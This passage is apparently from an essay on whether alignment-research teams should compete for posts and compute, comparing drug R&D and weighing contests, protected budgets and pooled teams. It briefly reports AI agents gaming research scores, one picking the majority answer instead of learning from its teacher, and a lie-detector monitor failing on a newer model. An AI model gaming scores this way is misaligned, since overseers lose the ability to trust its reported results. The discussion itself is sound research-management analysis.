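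Alignment researchers already have trouble learning from each other's failures. According to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the field has almost no common knowledge of which projects people have abandoned, or why. Internal competition would make this worse if it gave teams another reason to keep quiet about their failures.

### Would researchers believe the threat of closure?

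Many people doubted that GSK would close any of its units. Safety researchers have less reason to doubt that their teams could be closed, after OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams. But a threat of closure motivates people only if good work protects them from it. The Superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised, so other researchers may conclude that their results matter less than their company's priorities.

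The table sets out the comparison, and its last column marks how much of it rests on evidence about alignment research itself.

| Condition | Drug research | Alignment research | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of success | Trials in patients | Tests on current models | Evidence that success on small models sometimes fails to carry over |
| Results within the cycle | Slow, but a decisive result eventually comes | Fast, but the decisive result may come too late | Evidence for the speed; argument for the rest |
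| Independent failure | More likely when teams choose different targets | Several common techniques share weaknesses | Expert judgement |
| Substitutes or layers | Mostly substitutes | Often layers | Argument and arithmetic |
| Need for each other's findings | Programmes benefit from related work | Probably similar | Mostly analogy; single runs with AI agents |
| Credible closure | GSK closed 3 of 38 units in one review | Companies have closed teams | A few cases |

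### The case for a contest

The head of a safety organisation has usually got there by believing in a particular approach. If she made her name in interpretability, the best recruits and the most computing power will tend to go to interpretability, and a researcher with a different idea has nobody to appeal to. A yearly review by a board that includes outsiders gives him a regular hearing. This protects against shared mistakes as well as favouritism, at least if the outsiders come from other traditions. Bowkis and colleagues recall one such mistake, the widespread belief among nineteenth-century physicists in the ether, a medium thought to carry light, despite a lack of evidence.

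A contest also makes each team commit to a goal. A team with no deadline can describe whatever it found as what it was looking for. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by making each of their AI agents write a short paper about its method, which the system froze before any results came in. A board could ask its research teams to do the same. For example, an interpretability team might predict that by next December its tools will detect 80% of the lies told by a model it has never studied.

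Finally, a contest takes people and computing power away from work that has stalled. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to do this quickly. In its model of an AI company, safety knowledge lowers every later risk, so the same research is worth more if it comes early. If a team of 20 has stopped making progress, keeping it going for another three years uses 60 researcher-years during the period when they would do the most good.

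Only this last benefit depends on a team losing funding. An organisation can appoint outsiders to its board and require written predictions while guaranteeing every team's budget. A contest is therefore most attractive to a head of research who has good evidence that some work has stalled but can't bring herself to stop it.

### The case against

A safety team's most valuable finding is sometimes that its own method doesn't work. Anthropic wrote that if alignment turns out to be practically impossible, its role will be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. A team that depends on a yearly ranking has little reason to produce evidence that its own method fails.

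Selective reporting can make a test almost worthless. Suppose 30% of the methods under study are sound, meaning they would still work on much more capable models. A sound method passes a test on today's models 90% of the time, and an unsound one passes 60% of the time, because today's models are easier to handle. If a team runs the test once and reports the result, a pass raises the chance that the method is sound from 30% to 39%. If the team runs three independent versions and reports only the best result, nearly every method will pass, and the reported pass raises the chance only to 31%. If the team reports all three results and all are passes, the chance rises to 59%.

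Drug companies have this problem too, but a regulator examines their drugs before the public can buy them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned system before anybody notices the error. They add that separate studies may not provide independent evidence. Ten papers might each suggest a new model is safe, but if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, one mistake could undermine them all. Teams that hid their failures would make such a mistake harder to find.

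Rival teams have good reason to expose each other's failures, which is an advantage over a friendly organisation where nobody wants to embarrass a colleague. But a rival can expose only what it can test. Each team knows which experiments it ran and dropped, and competition gives it a strong motive not to disclose them. Rivalry therefore works best for finding flaws in finished methods that anyone can run, and is least likely to bring out the early failed experiments that would save other people the most time.

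### Three designs for 60 researchers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists separate Google DeepMind teams for interpretability, scalable oversight (using AI systems to help oversee other AI systems), and preventing loss of control. A hypothetical organisation with a similar mix might have 60 researchers and three approaches: interpretability, scalable oversight, and monitoring, in which a second AI system checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble.

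The interpretability team has built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activations. It catches 90% of lies in the current model. In October a member of the team tries it on a newer model and finds that it catches only 55%. The oversight team already uses the detector to check its own experiments, and the monitoring team plans to build on it.

In a yearly contest between three teams of 20 researchers, a board ranks the teams each December and moves five posts from the lowest to the highest. Before October, each team was equally likely to finish in any place, so on average the interpretability team would neither gain nor lose posts. If it reports its October result, its chance of coming last rises from one in three to two in three, and its chance of coming first falls from one in three to one in six. On average, it would then lose 2.5 posts. Reporting would save the other two teams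 months of work, but the interpretability team would get none of that benefit.

The head of the interpretability team can delay the result without lying, by making a reasonable request for more tests that will take until January. The board meets without the result, and the other teams go on using the detector. If the monitoring team discovers the fault itself, it will report it eagerly, and the organisation will then spend some time arguing about whether a rival's test was fair.

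With protected budgets and an outside test, each of the three teams has 17 researchers, guaranteed for four years. The other nine researchers maintain shared tools and a register of failed experiments. An outside group runs the teams' methods on every new model, using a test that none of the teams has seen, and all three get the result on the same day. The test would have found the fault by itself within weeks, so the interpretability team gains little by waiting.

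The interpretability team keeps its 17 people and can study why the detector failed. But the organisation has enough computing power to try only one method on a very large model, and because of the failure it now chooses a different one. Methods compete for this expensive trial, as drugs from gRED and pRED do at Roche, but the outcome does not affect the teams' basic budgets.

This design has drawbacks. Nine of the 60 researchers no longer work on an approach of their own. If a team stalls after the first year, the guarantee still commits 51 researcher-years to it. The outsiders need access to new models, and METR has found unrestricted access hard to get. They also have to prevent teams from tuning their methods to the test. When Wen and colleagues tried to stop AI agents from gaming a score, limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten in hundreds of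 hours of research. Outsiders, too, can test the methods only on current models.

In one pooled team, all 60 researchers report to one head, who moves them between projects. The researcher who tested the detector reports the result at the next weekly meeting, which the people who rely on the detector also attend. Nobody's job is at risk, and the head can move ten people to other work by the following Monday. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its priorities in roughly this way, without an internal competition.

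The outcome depends heavily on the head. If she invented the detector, she may insist that the new test was unfair, just as the team behind Lilly's drug X32 explained away the drug's brain scans. If she never liked interpretability, she may use one bad result to end work on it. A researcher who disagrees has no separate budget to prove her wrong. Over several years, the 60 people may also come to think alike.

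| Design | When the other teams learn of the failure | What the interpretability team loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly contest | After the review, or when a rival finds it | 2.5 posts on average, if it reports | Teams gain by delaying bad news |
| Protected budgets, outside test | When the outsiders test the new model | A chance at the expensive trial | Stalled teams keep their money |
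| Pooled team | At the next meeting | Whatever the head decides | One person's judgement |

The contest does worst here because the team that holds the information would hurt its own chances by disclosing it. Adding the outside test would remove much of that problem, but teams would still compete to do well on a test that might measure the wrong thing. Of the other two designs, the pooled team is cheaper and faster. Protected budgets are worth the extra money if the approaches rest on truly different assumptions and no single head can be trusted to judge them all.

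That preference assumes a fairly small organisation whose members would mostly tell the truth if doing so did them no harm. A contest would be more useful to an organisation that suspected its members of idleness. Such an organisation could also soften the guarantee by moving a few posts at the end of the four years, with long notice like that HHMI gave to scientists whose appointments it ended.

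### When AI does much of the research

The hypothetical organisation makes teams compete for a limited number of research posts. But Wen's nine AI agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour including computing costs. If labour becomes that cheap, an organisation can afford to try many more ideas and has much less reason to hold a contest for posts. Teams would instead compete for computing power and for people they trust to check the results.

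Inside an AI company, an alignment team's rival for computing power may be another department rather than another alignment team. Gan gives a hypothetical company that spends 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Three alignment teams sharing the safety portion equally would get about 1.7% each, and a contest that moved a quarter of one team's share to another would shift about 0.4% of the company's total. Persuading the company to move one percentage point from capability research to safety would increase safety's share by a fifth. Three teams that had spent the year criticising each other would probably be worse at making that argument together.

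Cheap AI labour lowers the cost of parallel research, but it may also make the teams more alike. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more correlated errors than human research, because the agents share training data and often an underlying model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had five coding agents write 48 versions of the same program using 23 different models. Many of the versions shared the same faults. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more similar as the models improve, and that an AI judge favours models resembling itself. An organisation's interpretability and oversight teams could therefore make the same mistake, even in separate buildings, if they relied on the same agent.

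Assigning different research directions sometimes helps. Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that each started from a different direction with nine that chose for themselves. The agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as having a model train on its own answers, and made less progress. The instructions could be vague, and Anthropic found that prescribing a detailed workflow made results worse. In Chen's later study, however, giving five agents different human proposals to start from did not improve their results. Assigned directions may therefore help only on some problems, but they are much easier to try than a contest. A research director only has to tell each group where to start, and can leave the method to them.

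Finding enough people to check the results may be harder. If each of the 60 researchers supervised five agents, and each agent produced one result a week, the organisation would have 300 results to check every week. At two days each, that would take 120 people. The organisation would have to leave most results unchecked or rely on automatic tests. Anthropic suggests that evaluation could replace the supply of ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

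This is a reason to move people out of the three teams and into shared evaluation, and it strengthens the case against having human teams compete for a reviewer's approval. If agents can produce hundreds of versions of a result, a team under pressure can pick the one that looks most convincing. Bowkis and colleagues make the related point that when agents are trained to satisfy human reviewers, the errors that survive will be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing.

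A contest among AI agents is easier to defend. An organisation can stop one agent's work and give its computing power to another without ending anyone's career, and the losing agent's records remain available to everyone. Such contests suit problems with a reliable score. Even on a problem of this kind, one of Wen's agents found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model choose it instead of learning from its teacher. In a separate study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, according to Anthropic's summary.

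For problems without a reliable score, people would still have to choose which research directions should get computing power. Bowkis and colleagues compare this future role to that of a funding body assessing the results of its grants, but they also list the choice among the tasks at which human judgement is unreliable. Cheap research labour would therefore give the head of a safety organisation more proposals without a better way to choose between them.
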